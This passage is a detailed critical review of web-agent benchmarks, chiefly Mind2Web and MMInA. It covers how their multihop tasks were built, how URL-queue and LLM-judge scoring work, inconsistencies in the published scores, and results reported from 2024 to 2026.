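|---|---|
| Reasonable action that differs from the recording | 39.2% |
| Different use or order of filters | 11.4% |
| Mistake in reasoning | 21.5% |
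| Confusion between similar elements | 20.3% |
| Suspected fault in the labels or screenshots | 7.6% |

The first two rows make up just over half of all errors. One of the reasonable actions was to look for Nike shoes by opening the Nike brand page, when the annotator had opened the "Shoes" category. Another was to use the search bar instead of filters.

This is good evidence that the offline score underestimates agents, but the exact share is uncertain because it comes from one model and a small sample. The researchers also judged the alternative actions from saved pages, without carrying them out to see whether they led to the goal. For instance, a brand page might lack the filter needed at the next step.

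Röder and colleagues also measured how accuracy falls between the model's first answer and the agent's final action. SeeAct divides each page into sections, and the model may propose an action in every one. When GPT-4o was given the section that contained the right element, it described that element correctly 70.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 62.9% after the agent turned the description into a specific element and operation. It then fell to 48.8% if the agent chose the first proposal from any section, or to 54.3% if a language model compared the proposals. The final step score therefore depends on the design of the whole agent as well as on how well the model interprets the page.

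### Scores reported in 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, but more recent papers have improved on them less than one might expect. The table lists step success rates for some early and recent systems. Flan-T5-XL ran on the text version of Mind2Web, and the others ran on the multimodal version. The averages weight the three test sets equally.

| System | Year | Cross-Task | Cross-Website | Cross-Domain | Average |
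|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct with Flan-T5-XL | 2023 | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% | 43.5% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 2024 | 40.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 36.5% |
| Aguvis 7B | 2024 | 60.4% | 54.6% | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| BrowserForge, 9B model | 2026 | – | – | – | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B with decision heads | 2026 | 50.1% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| GUI-R1-7B with Bel | 2026 | – | – | – | 53.5% |

Aguvis, a model with 7 billion parameters that works from screenshots alone, has the highest score in the table, published in 2024. Gan and colleagues quote its published results next to their own. Their best system, the Qwen3-VL entry, scores lower on all three test sets. They point out that the comparison is only approximate because published systems choose from different sets of candidates or from the full page.

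The 2026 papers had aims besides setting a record. Gan and colleagues wanted to make agents faster by reading decisions from a model's internal states instead of having it write them out. In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice on a wide range of websites improves an agent. They collected task recordings from 203,238 websites, excluded sites that appear in test benchmarks, and trained two models on a cleaned sample. The average step score rose from 38.2% to 43.8% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 40.0% to 45.1% for one with 9 billion. The gains support their claim that the recordings are useful, but don't show how well a much larger model would do.

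In *Bel*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved existing agents without training them and achieved the highest 2026 average in the table. At each step, they took the agent's usual action and eight more samples from the same model. They drew each proposed click on its own copy of the screenshot, and a separate model estimated the probability that the action was right. The agent kept its usual action unless that action had a low score and another proposal was clearly better.

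Step success rose from 47.8% to 53.5% for GUI-R1-7B, a model trained to operate screens, and from 38.0% to 50.8% for the smaller GUI-R1-3B. A majority vote among the smaller model's proposals gave 42.5%. In many cases, then, the right action was already among the model's samples, but the model would not have chosen it. Scoring a single answer per step underestimates what such a model can propose, though an agent that uses the better method also has to generate the extra samples and run the second model.

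Fan and colleagues report higher averages on six other test sets, including 68.2% for GUI-R1-7B, but those sets use looser scoring rules. A click counts as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen from the recorded point. Typed text passes with an F1 of 0.5, so "Brooklyn NY" would have been accepted.

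## How MMInA was built

Each Mind2Web task takes place on a single website, but people often need several for one task. Someone planning a trip may read about a city on one site, look for flights on another and find a hotel on a third. Tian and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore built MMInA to test agents on tasks like this. They posted a first version of the paper in April 2024 and published the final one in July 2025.

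### Several websites, and pictures as well as text

One of Tian and colleagues' two complaints about earlier benchmarks was that tasks rarely crossed from one website to another. By their count, tasks in WebArena and VisualWebArena involve an average of 1.06 and 1.05 websites, and never more than two. WebVoyager tasks average 2.40 websites, with a maximum of four, while MMInA tasks average 2.85, with a maximum of ten.

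The other complaint was that agents could complete many tasks from text alone. A shopper looking for a blue cotton shirt may have to check the photograph for the colour. MMInA therefore includes questions about what things look like, such as whether two chairs both have armrests. Not all of these questions require a picture. One asks which of two office chairs is furrier, and the product name of one chair includes "Faux Fur".

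Images matter in tasks that stay on one website. GPT-4 completed 14.37% of these tasks when given only the accessibility tree, and 38.58% when also given written descriptions of the images. In tasks of two to four hops, however, adding the descriptions lowered its task success rate from 9.09% to 3.79%, so their benefit there is much less certain.

### One trip, hop by hop

MMInA divides each task into hops, one for each website. One request, in the task files on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, asks whether Tianjin or Chengdu has a Ferris wheel in the city centre. It then asks for a flight to that city, a hotel and some music events. The agent has to:

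1. use Wikipedia to find out that the city is Tianjin;
2. search for flights to Tianjin on Momondo, a travel search site;
3. search for hotels there on Trip.com;
4. search for music events there on Eventbrite.

Each hop takes several actions. For example, reading about two cities to compare them counts as one hop when both articles are on Wikipedia. Tian and colleagues say comparisons like this are why four-hop tasks take more actions on average than five-hop tasks.

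The word "book" in these requests is misleading, because under the instructions a booking is finished as soon as the agent clicks the search button. The agent may first have to set details such as three adults and one child for a hotel, but it never chooses a flight, compares prices or enters a passenger's name. This keeps the test from placing real orders, but it also leaves out much of the work of booking. An MMInA hop ends much earlier than the live tests by Zheng and colleagues, which stopped just before the final submission. In the truck rental example from the first section, the agent would be finished before it had to find the lowest rate.

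### Writing the tasks

Three annotators, all experienced web users, built the dataset. They worked from shared guidelines and sample annotations, and each labelled a different part. They then cross-checked the tasks for variety and the answers for accuracy.

The annotators began with templates and made between two and ten tasks from each. In the comparison tasks on Hugging Face, for example, the question "Which city has a red tower, Tokyo or San Francisco?" opens nine tasks. Three continue with a hotel search for different numbers of guests, and the others with flights, car hire, YouTube videos, Twitter posts, events or music events. Many of the same endings follow a question about a white television tower in Wuhan or Nanjing.

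This gives the benchmark more tasks cheaply, but the tasks are not independent. An agent that picks San Francisco will go on to search for the wrong city in all nine. If tasks come in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n tasks carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With groups of nine and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, for example, 100 tasks would provide only as much information as 20 independent ones. The real correlation is unknown, but small differences between agents on these tasks are weaker evidence than they would be if the tasks were independent.

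For MMInA's questions, the team reused 108 question-and-answer pairs from WebQA, a 2022 dataset of questions that draw on both text and images. They also adapted WebQA's question styles and had GPT-4V generate similar questions, such as a request to buy a yellow jacket online. They wrote other questions by hand to add variety.

Most multihop tasks are about travel. They start with a question about a place, which the agent answers on Wikipedia, and the answer usually determines the destination. Tian and colleagues then randomly chose subtasks, such as booking flights, reserving hotels and exchanging currency, and joined them into one request. A few other tasks combine buying food on Amazon with finding recipes.

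A nine-hop task about Seattle, also on Hugging Face, shows the result:

| Hop | Website | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia | Check whether the Amazon Spheres building looks like a white silkworm pupa |
| 2 | OneStopMarket | Find some jackets |
| 3 | Nomadic Matt | Find a travel guide to Seattle |
| 4 | Xe | Convert 100 Singapore dollars to US dollars |
| 5 | Trip.com | Search for a hotel |
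| 6 | Trip.com | Search for a rental car |
| 7 | YouTube | Search for videos |
| 8 | Momondo | Search for a flight |
| 9 | Time Out | Search for local food |

Few people would plan a trip in this order and, more importantly, the hops hardly depend on one another. The request names Seattle, so an agent that assumed the answer to the first question was yes could complete the last eight hops without looking at the building. The hotel dates do not have to match the flight, and the car does not have to fit a budget. In the Tianjin task, the later hops depend on the first answer, but not on each other. Long MMInA tasks therefore test whether an agent can keep track of its progress through a list of errands. They are a weaker test of planning, in which a choice on one site limits the choices on the next.

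### Are the tasks human-written?

Tian and colleagues say that all 1,050 tasks are human-written and that the three annotators built the dataset from scratch. This is hard to reconcile with their account of reusing WebQA pairs, using questions from GPT-4V and joining subtasks at random. It would be fairer to say that people designed, selected and checked the tasks, but some of the wording and much of the structure came from other sources.

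The difference matters because a randomly assembled request is weak evidence of what users ask for. GPT-4V is also one of the models that the researchers later tested, and a model may score a little higher on questions it generated. Tian and colleagues do not say how many questions were generated, so readers cannot estimate the size of any advantage.

### Recording the shortest path

The annotators completed each task by the shortest route they could find and recorded the websites that any successful run would have to visit. Tian and colleagues call this approach "minimalist" and describe the annotators as "omniscient readers" who already know where everything is.

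Unlike a Mind2Web recording, an MMInA recording specifies only the websites an agent must visit. An agent can take a different route through a site, or visit unnecessary sites, and still complete the task.

The average task takes 12.9 actions, or about 4.5 per hop. These counts probably come from the annotators' shortest routes, in which case an agent that has to explore will need more actions. In one of the easier tasks on Hugging Face, the agent must check whether trees surround the Archibald Fountain in Sydney and, if they do, find a flight there. This task has two hops and five recorded actions.

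The recordings contain some mistakes. The list of required sites for the Tianjin task includes Wikipedia, the flight search and the event search, but leaves out the hotel site, so an agent could ignore the hotel request without penalty.

### Six folders of tasks

Hugging Face's *[MMInA] Dataset Card* divides the 1,050 tasks into six folders:

| Folder | Tasks | Hops per task | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
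| normal | 176 | 2–3 | Ordinary multihop tasks |
| compare | 100 | 2–4 | Tasks that open with a comparison |
| multi567 | 180 | 5–7 | Longer multihop tasks |
| multipro | 86 | 8–10 | The longest tasks |
| shopping | 200 | 1 | Questions about products in one online shop |
| wikipedia | 308 | 1 | Questions to answer from Wikipedia, including the 108 from WebQA |

The average of 2.85 hops does not represent the typical task well, because almost half of the tasks (508) have one hop and 266 have five or more. The 542 multihop tasks average about 4.6 hops.

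The tasks contain 2,989 hops in total. Single-hop tasks account for 17% of these and tasks with five or more hops for about 61%, so an overall hop success rate mainly reflects the long tasks. The 61% is approximate because the paper's breakdown by length covers only 520 of the multihop tasks.

### Fourteen websites, used unequally

Tian and colleagues count 14 websites, though three of them are Trip.com's hotel, car hire and train pages. An agent that moves from the hotel page to the car hire page therefore makes a new hop without leaving Trip.com. The table shows how the hops are distributed.

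| Website | Purpose | Share of hops |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Looking up facts and pictures | 28.4% |
| OneStopMarket | Shopping | 13.0% |
| Momondo | Flights | 10.5% |
| Trip.com | Hotels | 10.3% |
| Trip.com | Car hire | 9.2% |
| Twitter | Searching posts | 7.1% |
| YouTube | Searching videos | 6.0% |
| Time Out | Local food | 5.7% |
| Nomadic Matt | Travel guides | 5.6% |
| Xe | Currency exchange | 2.9% |
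| Eventbrite | Events | 0.9% |
| Trip.com | Trains | 0.2% |
| Amazon | Buying food | 0.2% |
| Allrecipes | Recipes | 0.1% |

The last three rows total about 15 hops in the whole benchmark, so MMInA provides almost no evidence on how well an agent handles those sites. Wikipedia accounts for about 850 hops, which equals the 308 single-hop Wikipedia tasks plus one hop for each of the 542 multihop tasks. This suggests that nearly every multihop task includes a Wikipedia question.

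Wikipedia and the shop are frozen copies, so the single-hop tasks don't use live websites. Tian and colleagues explain that most sites have protections that make it hard for a program to download their images. This also limits where the benchmark can ask about pictures. In the Seattle task, for example, only the question about the building clearly requires the agent to look at a picture. The later hops are searches it could do from text.

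### What the agent receives

In a multihop task, the agent's instructions begin with general guidance on accessibility trees and the available actions, some rules and a few short examples. The task itself has three parts:

- The end conditions explain when each hop is finished, which for bookings and searches is when the agent clicks the search button. They also tell the agent to return the final web address as its answer once everything is done.
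- The list of websites gives an address for each kind of errand. The Seattle task lists 11 and the Sydney task eight.
- The request comes last, in ordinary English.

With this list, an agent doesn't have to find flight or hotel sites itself, but it must choose which listed site fits each part of the request. The list also includes sites that the task doesn't need, which can mislead the agent. Tian and colleagues observed that after a failure, agents working on a single site tended to keep trying there, while agents on multihop tasks often switched to another listed site.

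The Wikipedia address in the Seattle and Sydney tasks is missing a letter and probably doesn't work. Agents start on the correct page, so the error would matter only if they left Wikipedia and tried to return through the list.

Single-hop instructions can be much simpler. In *mmina / shopping /10.json* on Hugging Face, the task text is only a question about the colour of a cake box, and the agent starts in the shop. The gap between an agent's single-hop and multihop scores therefore reflects the longer instructions and the need to choose among sites in multihop tasks, as well as the number of websites.

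At each step, the agent receives the accessibility tree of the current page. The test program also downloads the images in view and draws each one's element number on it, so the agent can find the image in the tree. For models that cannot take images, Tian and colleagues either left the images out or replaced them with captions generated by the BLIP-2 model.

### What the agent can do

The agent has 12 kinds of action, which Tian and colleagues took from VisualWebArena. They include clicking, typing and scrolling, and the agent can also give a written answer. The test program carries out each action in a browser through Playwright, the library Deng and colleagues used to record Mind2Web. In MMInA, an agent may have to scroll before it receives the image it needs, whereas Mind2Web never requires scrolling because it supplies the whole saved page.

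Tian and colleagues describe the whole arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. It has four parts:

⟨S, A, P, R⟩

S is the set of possible states, which includes everything on the internet and the state of the browser and the agent. A is the set of actions. P is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, and R is the result, a pass or fail for each hop. At each step t, the agent receives only an observation, o_t, instead of the full state. The observation consists of the accessibility tree, the linked images and the history of earlier actions and states.

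Researchers control P in a simulated shop because they decide what every button does. But P on live sites such as Momondo and Trip.com is up to their owners, so the same action may lead to a different page from one month to the next.

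## How MMInA decides that a hop or a task succeeded

Most of MMInA's websites change over time, so its test program cannot compare an agent's run with saved pages. Instead, it checks the answers the agent writes and the web addresses the agent reaches. In single-hop tasks, the agent's answer decides the result. In multihop tasks, the program mostly checks addresses, in a fixed order.

### Checking a written answer

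Tian and colleagues took two answer checks from WebArena and chose between them according to the task.

The stricter check, `must_include`, is a keyword test. Each task has a list of required keywords, and an answer passes if it contains all of them, whatever else it says. In a constructed example, the question is which of two office chairs is furrier, and the required keyword is "Hi&Yeah", the brand of the furrier one. The answer "I can't tell whether the Hi&Yeah chair or the Armen Living chair is furrier" would pass, while "the one with the faux fur seat" would fail despite being correct.

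The looser check, `fuzzy_match`, uses a language model (GPT-3.5-Turbo in the original tests). The model receives the agent's answer as a statement, along with the question of whether it would be correct to infer the reference answer from it. The agent's answer passes if the model replies "Yes". Tian and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers "yellow" when the reference is "gold", which a language model may accept even though a keyword test would reject it.

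The prompt does not include the question, which can cause errors. In another constructed example, the question is whether two chairs both have armrests, and the reference answer is "Yes". An agent that answers "Both chairs have armrests" is right, but the judging model may well reject the answer because it receives only that sentence and the word "Yes", with nothing to show what "Yes" refers to. The check also works in only one direction, so a vague answer can fail where an over-precise one passes. For example, "navy blue" implies "blue", but not the reverse.

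Researchers have since replaced the judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FocusMem*, used Gemini-3.1-Pro for MMInA's fuzzy match on all the Wikipedia and shopping tasks. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-scaling Continuous Memory for GUI Agent*, also had a language model compare the final answer with the reference. Gan and colleagues likewise used GPT-5.5 for WebArena's fuzzy match. Newer models should make fewer mistakes as judges, but the difference between a 2024 score and a 2026 score then reflects a change of judge as well as agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the same prompts for every method reduces judge bias but doesn't remove it.

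### Working through a queue of hops

For a multihop task, the test program keeps a queue of conditions, one for each hop, with an END marker after the last. A task with N hops therefore has a queue of length N + 1. The procedure is:

1. Put the N conditions in the queue in the required order, followed by END.
2. Compare what the agent has found or reached with the condition at the front of the queue. This condition may be an answer, such as the name of a city, or a web address.
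3. If they match, mark the hop as passed and remove the condition. If not, leave the queue as it is.
4. Count the task as a success if the agent meets every condition and reaches END.

Some conditions are hard to express as one exact address, so the task files also contain keywords. For a flight search, the keyword is the destination airport's three-letter code.

The table shows a made-up run. The task is to find out which city, Tokyo or San Francisco, has a red tower, then find a flight to that city and a hotel there. The three conditions are that the agent reaches the Wikipedia article on Tokyo, a search for flights to Tokyo on Momondo, and a search for hotels in Tokyo on Trip.com.

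| What the agent does | Condition at the front | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the article on San Francisco | Tokyo article | No match |
| Opens the article on Tokyo | Tokyo article | Hop 1 passed |
| Searches for a hotel in Tokyo | Flight search | No match |
| Searches for a flight to Tokyo | Flight search | Hop 2 passed |
| Returns to the hotel results | Hotel search | Hop 3 passed |
| Reports that it has finished | END | Task passed |

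The detour to San Francisco did not affect the score, because agents may visit unnecessary pages. The first hotel search was correct but did not count, because the flight condition was still at the front of the queue. If the agent had stopped after finding the flight, it would have passed two of the three hops and failed the task.

### How the fixed order affects the scores

Let N_i be the number of hops in task i, and k_i the number the agent passes. The two success rates are then:

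hop success rate = (sum of all k_i) / (sum of all N_i)

task success rate = share of tasks in which k_i = N_i and the agent reaches END

An agent that never meets the first condition has k_i = 0, whatever it does afterwards. In the nine-hop Seattle task from the previous section, an agent that failed the first hop but completed the other eight would score 0 out of 9. Tian and colleagues say they enforced the order for simplicity.

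The fixed order also lowers the hop success rate on longer tasks, even if each hop is equally difficult. Suppose an agent that reaches a hop has a probability p of passing it. Its expected hop success rate on tasks of N hops is:

(p + p² + … + p^N) / N

With p = 0.5, this gives 37.5% for two-hop tasks and about 14% for seven-hop tasks. The agent is just as likely to complete each hop it reaches in the longer tasks, but it reaches a smaller share of them. A drop in hop success rate as tasks get longer therefore doesn't by itself show that long tasks confuse agents.

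The fixed order may also explain why Gemini-Pro, without image captions, passed 34.12% of the hops in tasks of two to four hops but completed only 0.76% of those tasks. Tian and colleagues attribute this to agents wandering between sites when they lack information. But most of these tasks have two hops, and an agent that always passed the first hop of a two-hop task and never the second would have a hop success rate of 50% and a task success rate of zero. Gemini-Pro would get scores like these if it usually passed the first hop and then got stuck, whether or not it wandered.

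### What reaching the right address proves

Tian and colleagues chose to check addresses because the content of live pages changes often. A list of flights may change within an hour, but the address of a search for flights to Tokyo is likely to keep the same form. The check also accepts any route through a site, so it avoids many of the false failures in Mind2Web.

An address proves only what it contains and what the program looks for. If the only keyword for a flight search is the airport code, the agent must have entered the right destination, but it could have chosen the wrong date or number of passengers. The keyword can also be too narrow. If it were HND, for Tokyo's Haneda airport, an agent that searched for flights to Narita would fail, although Narita also serves Tokyo. (Both cases are constructed.)

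An agent can pass a Wikipedia hop by reaching the right article without understanding it. If the condition is the address of the Tokyo article, an agent that opened the Tokyo and San Francisco articles would pass even if it concluded that the red tower was in San Francisco. The mistake would then show up in the flight search, where the agent would enter the wrong destination. When the request itself names the city, as in the Seattle task, a wrong conclusion may not affect the later hops.

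Tian and colleagues describe the hop success rate both as the share of successful visits to the target websites and as a count of successful completions at each site. The difference matters because opening Momondo is much easier than filling in its search form. Their description of the queue supports the second, stricter meaning, since the agent has to arrive at the "desired flight search page".

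Addresses can also change. The address of the frozen Wikipedia copy includes its release date, January 2024, so it changes with each release. Tian and colleagues advise users to check for the current address, though they say the change does not affect their experiments. On commercial sites, a redesign could change the format of search addresses and cause a correct search to be scored as a failure.

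In the first version of their paper, Tian and colleagues acknowledged that their multihop checks relied mainly on keywords in URLs or on other indirect evidence. In both versions, they propose scoring the agent's actions in future. This could catch a wrong date, but they would have to decide which actions to accept. If they accepted only the actions in a single recording of the task, they would reject valid alternatives, as Mind2Web does. Checking more of the URL, including the dates and number of guests when a site puts them there, would catch some of the same errors without requiring the agent to follow a particular route.

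### The published results

The table shows some of the results from the 2025 version of the paper, all of them now dated. The GPT-4V, GPT-4 and Gemini models are from 2023 and early 2024, and Tian and colleagues added the DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o results later. The DeepSeek model is a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the full DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o appears twice because the researchers tested it with two sets of inputs.

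| Agent | Tasks, 1 hop | Tasks, 2–4 hops | Tasks, 5+ hops | All tasks | All hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text only | 14.37% | 9.09% | 0% | 9.34% | 12.26% |
| GPT-4 with captions | 38.58% | 3.79% | 0% | 19.85% | 13.50% |
| GPT-4V | 42.91% | 3.03% | 0% | 21.77% | 13.89% |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 28.94% | 1.51% | 1.13% | 18.40% | 10.66% |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision with memory | 39.17% | 10.61% | 1.13% | 20.13% | 14.27% |
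| DeepSeek-R1 32B with captions | 47.68% | 0% | 0% | 23.07% | 11.11% |
| GPT-4o, first set of inputs | 21.90% | 3.85% | 0% | 11.61% | 5.94% |
| GPT-4o, second set of inputs | 27.45% | 3.32% | 0% | 14.04% | 14.36% |
| Humans | 99.02% | 95.34% | 88.12% | 96.25% | 98.43% |

Different agents lead on different measures. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest overall task success rate, even though it completed no multihop tasks, because single-site tasks carry so much weight in the total. GPT-4o has the highest hop success rate, and Gemini-Pro-Vision with memory completed the most multihop tasks. The multihop results are the most informative because MMInA is designed to test work across several websites. Every agent scored close to zero on all but the shorter multihop tasks.

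The human scores are averages for three people who knew nothing about the tasks beforehand. The scores suggest that nearly all the tasks were possible at the time and that the checks rarely rejected a competent run. But people failed about one in eight of the tasks with five or more hops, whether through their own mistakes, faults in the tasks or overly strict checks. Even a perfect agent might therefore score below 100% on these longer tasks.

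### Totals that do not follow from their parts

Most of the percentages are precise enough to work out how many tasks they represent. GPT-4V's 42.91% is 218 of the 508 single-hop tasks, and its 3.03% is 8 of 264 tasks with two to four hops. Gemini-Pro-Vision's 1.13% is 3 of 266 tasks with five or more hops. These groups total 1,038 tasks, 12 fewer than the benchmark contains. The missing tasks probably have two to four hops, since the dataset has 276 tasks of that length.

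The next table adds up the completed tasks and divides by 1,038.

| Agent | 1 hop | 2–4 hops | 5+ hops | Total | Calculated rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text only | 73 | 24 | 0 | 97 | 9.34% | 9.34% |
| GPT-4 with captions | 196 | 10 | 0 | 206 | 19.85% | 19.85% |
| GPT-4V | 218 | 8 | 0 | 226 | 21.77% | 21.77% |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 147 | 4 | 3 | 154 | 14.84% | 18.40% |
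| Gemini-Pro-Vision with memory | 199 | 28 | 3 | 230 | 22.16% | 20.13% |

The totals for GPT-4 and GPT-4V match the results by hop count, but neither total for Gemini-Pro-Vision does. If the results by hop count are right, Gemini-Pro-Vision with memory did slightly better than GPT-4V, and memory raised its overall rate by 7.3 points, compared with only 1.7 points in the published totals. Both versions of the paper have the same figures, and neither explains the difference.

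The DeepSeek-R1 totals fit a full set of 1,050 tasks, so the "all tasks" column uses more than one denominator. This matters little for the ranking, because dividing GPT-4V's 226 successes by 1,050 would lower its rate to 21.52%, still below DeepSeek-R1. The human totals are also too high for their component scores, which imply success rates of about 95.3% for tasks and 95.5% for hops.

MMInA's published hop success rate for Gemini-Pro with captions on long tasks, 0.05%, is impossible. It amounts to about one hop out of roughly 1,800, but the model completed 0.38% of the long tasks, or one task, so it must have passed at least five hops. A missing digit would explain this, but that is a guess.

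The counts of completed hops and completed tasks also don't match. In Tian and colleagues' breakdown of results by hop position, GPT-4V passed the second hop in 11% of the 200 two-hop tasks, so it met both conditions in 22 tasks. Yet it completed only 8 of all the tasks with two to four hops. The END marker could account for the other 14 if GPT-4V reached the last address but did not finish properly, and Tian and colleagues did observe agents lingering on a hop after completing it. The figures may also come from slightly different runs, because the breakdown covers 520 multihop tasks and the main results cover 530. Even if the END marker is the reason, failures to stop were a small share of the failures in two-hop tasks, because GPT-4V missed at least one of the two conditions in 178 of them.

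### Does the first hop become harder in longer tasks?

Tian and colleagues report that agents are less likely to pass the first hop when a task has more hops. This surprised them, because later hops should not affect the first one. They suggest that a longer list of possible websites gives the agent more ways to go wrong, and that the models reasoned poorly over long inputs.

GPT-4V's full results do not show a steady fall:

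| Hops in the task | Tasks | First hop passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 113 | 56.5% |
| 3 | 44 | 10 | 22.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 57 | 7 | 12.3% |
| 6 | 60 | 10 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 59 | 15 | 25.4% |
| 8 | 35 | 14 | 40.0% |
| 9 | 30 | 17 | 56.7% |
| 10 | 19 | 10 | 52.6% |

The success rate falls from two hops to five and then rises again. Most of the rise appears only in the appendix, because the main part of the paper stops at six hops. Among tasks with more than two hops, GPT-4V passed the first hop more often in longer tasks, with a rate of 16% for three to five hops and 33% for six to ten. Gemini-Pro-Vision's first-hop rate fell from 69% at two hops to 33% at three, then rose to 40% at four and 42% at five.

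Chance alone does not convincingly explain the variation above seven hops, though Tian and colleagues attribute it to chance because few tasks are that long. If the true first-hop success rate for nine-hop tasks were 25%, about the same as for seven-hop tasks, the probability of an agent passing the first hop in at least 17 of 30 independent tasks would be about 2 in 10,000. The rates for eight- and ten-hop tasks are also high.

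However, tasks from the same template are not independent, so a few easy opening questions could raise the rate for a whole group. The high rates at nine and ten hops would then come from the choice of questions, as could the low rates at four and five hops. Tian and colleagues say they aligned the meaning of the first hop across tasks, but the questions still differ. Some require comparing two cities, while the question in the Seattle task is about one named building.

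GPT-4V passed the first hop more often in two-hop tasks than in tasks with three to seven hops, but the results do not show that task length was the reason. A fairer test would keep the first hop the same and vary only the number of hops after it.

GPT-4V also did better on the first hop of two-hop tasks than on single-hop tasks, where it succeeded 42.91% of the time. This is likely because a single-hop task requires a correct written answer, whereas reaching the right page may be enough to pass a hop. The two rates are therefore weak evidence of whether the agent does better on the same task when it is part of a longer one.

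The breakdown suggests a larger problem at the second hop. Across all lengths, GPT-4V passed the first hop in 198 of the 520 tasks (38%), but it went on to pass the second in only 31 of those 198 (16%). Only one task got as far as a third hop. The first hop is usually a lookup on a frozen copy of Wikipedia, while the second often requires the agent to move to a live commercial site and fill in a form. The drop may be due to the harder site, the change of sites, or the agent's failure to notice that it had finished the first hop. The published figures cannot separate these causes.

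### Replaying earlier tasks

To help agents with multihop tasks, Tian and colleagues gave them a record of earlier runs. When an agent starts a task, the program adds the agent's last K tasks to the prompt, including the requests, the page content and the actions it took, so the agent can reuse a procedure that worked or avoid one that did not. The model does not change. The researchers call this record "procedural memory" to distinguish it from the general knowledge in the model's weights and the history of the current task.

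Each replayed task lengthens the prompt, and too many can distract the model. Replaying two tasks usually worked best, and larger histories gave smaller gains on the shopping and Wikipedia tasks.

With memory, Gemini-Pro-Vision's success rate on single-hop tasks rose from 28.94% to 39.17%, and the number of two- to four-hop tasks it completed rose from 4 to 28. It completed three of the longest tasks both with and without memory, so there is no sign that memory helped with those.

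The large gain on shorter multihop tasks may partly come from the benchmark's reuse of questions. Nine of its tasks, for example, share the red tower question. If similar tasks came one after another in the test, the replayed runs could give the agent the answer, or at least the right article. Tian and colleagues say the replayed runs come from tasks similar to the current one, but do not say that they excluded tasks from the same template. An agent can learn something useful from near-identical requests, but the gain would probably be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

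Zhang and colleagues had their agents retrieve recordings of successful runs on the same websites, but excluded any that matched the current task's template. Adding the full recordings to the prompt raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 42.2% to 45.1% on the Wikipedia tasks and from 41.0% to 45.5% on the shopping tasks. These gains are less than half the size of Gemini-Pro-Vision's gain on single-hop tasks. This makes it more plausible that shared templates caused the earlier gain, but does not prove it, because the model and the source of the recordings were also different.

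Better ways of storing experience helped more. *FocusMem*, a method from Zhang and colleagues, compresses each recording into a few numerical vectors, selects what is relevant to the current step and discards recordings that seem misleading. With the same model, it reached 65.3% on the Wikipedia tasks and 59.0% on the shopping tasks. The memory component had additional training on more than 23,000 successful runs, so the improvement does not come from replay alone.

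### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use MMInA mainly as a source of single-site tasks. Wu and colleagues tested models on the Wikipedia and shopping sets, as did Zhang and colleagues, while *Mem-W* (2026) reports only shopping results. None of the three includes the multihop tasks. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o completed 51.3% of the Wikipedia tasks and 37.0% of the shopping tasks, and Claude 4 completed 50.0% and 40.0%. In *FocusMem*, Qwen3-VL-32B scored highest, completing 69.8% and 62.5% without added memory.

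These figures are higher than those in the original paper, but they do not measure progress reliably. The next table shows the same models' shopping-task results in different studies, all without added memory.

| Model | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | *Mem-W*, 2026 | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 20.3% | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 1.0% | 5.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 19.5% | 41.0% |
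| Qwen3-VL-32B | – | 36.0% | 62.5% |

Qwen3-VL-32B scored 26.5 points higher in one 2026 study than in another. Both studies used the same model name and set of tasks, so the difference must come from something else, such as the instructions, the program that carries out the actions or the judge. A new method that scores 20 points above a result copied from another paper might therefore be no better than the method that produced that result. Comparisons within one study are much safer because every agent is tested with the same set-up.

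Since these studies leave out the multihop tasks, they cannot show whether newer agents have overcome the weakness that MMInA was built to measure. Recent results from another benchmark suggest that they have not. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) reports that its agent completed 540 of 764 single-site tasks (70.7%) but only 12 of 48 cross-site tasks (25.0%) on WebArena-Verified, a version of WebArena with the same number of tasks. The cross-site tasks also took more steps, and they may be harder for reasons other than the change of site. The 25% rate is still far above the near-zero rates of the first agents on MMInA's longer tasks.

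## The shopping and information-seeking subsets

Almost half of MMInA's tasks use only one website. Of these 508 single-hop tasks, 200 take place in an online shop and 308 on Wikipedia. The single-hop tasks account for most of the successes in the original results, and recent studies have used few of the benchmark's other tasks.

### Questions about products

The shop, OneStopMarket, runs offline on the researcher's own computer. One of its tasks, stored on Hugging Face, asks for the theme colour of the packaging of Choi Heong Yuen Bakery Almond Cakes. The reference answer is "red", and a language model judges whether the agent's answer implies it. The recorded solution takes two actions, so the task involves little beyond finding the product and looking at its picture.

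Other shopping tasks ask for different things:

- *mmina / shopping /14.json* asks which of two phones has a physical dial pad, the Alcatel GO FLIP V or the Samsung Galaxy Note 9. The stored answer is the Alcatel.
- *mmina / shopping /12.json* asks which of two packs of chocolate-covered pretzels is "more vibrant in color".
- *mmina / shopping /140.json* asks how many drawer handles there are on the most expensive kitchen furniture. The stored answer is 6, and the recorded solution takes seven actions.

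The last task is a reasonable test of whether an agent can use a shop. The agent has to find the right category, work out which item costs the most, open it and count the handles in the picture. The phone question is much easier. A language model could answer it without opening the shop, because one product name contains the word "FLIP" and the other phone is a well-known touchscreen model. The pretzel question also has a textual clue, the "M&M's" in one product name.

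### None of the tasks needs a purchase

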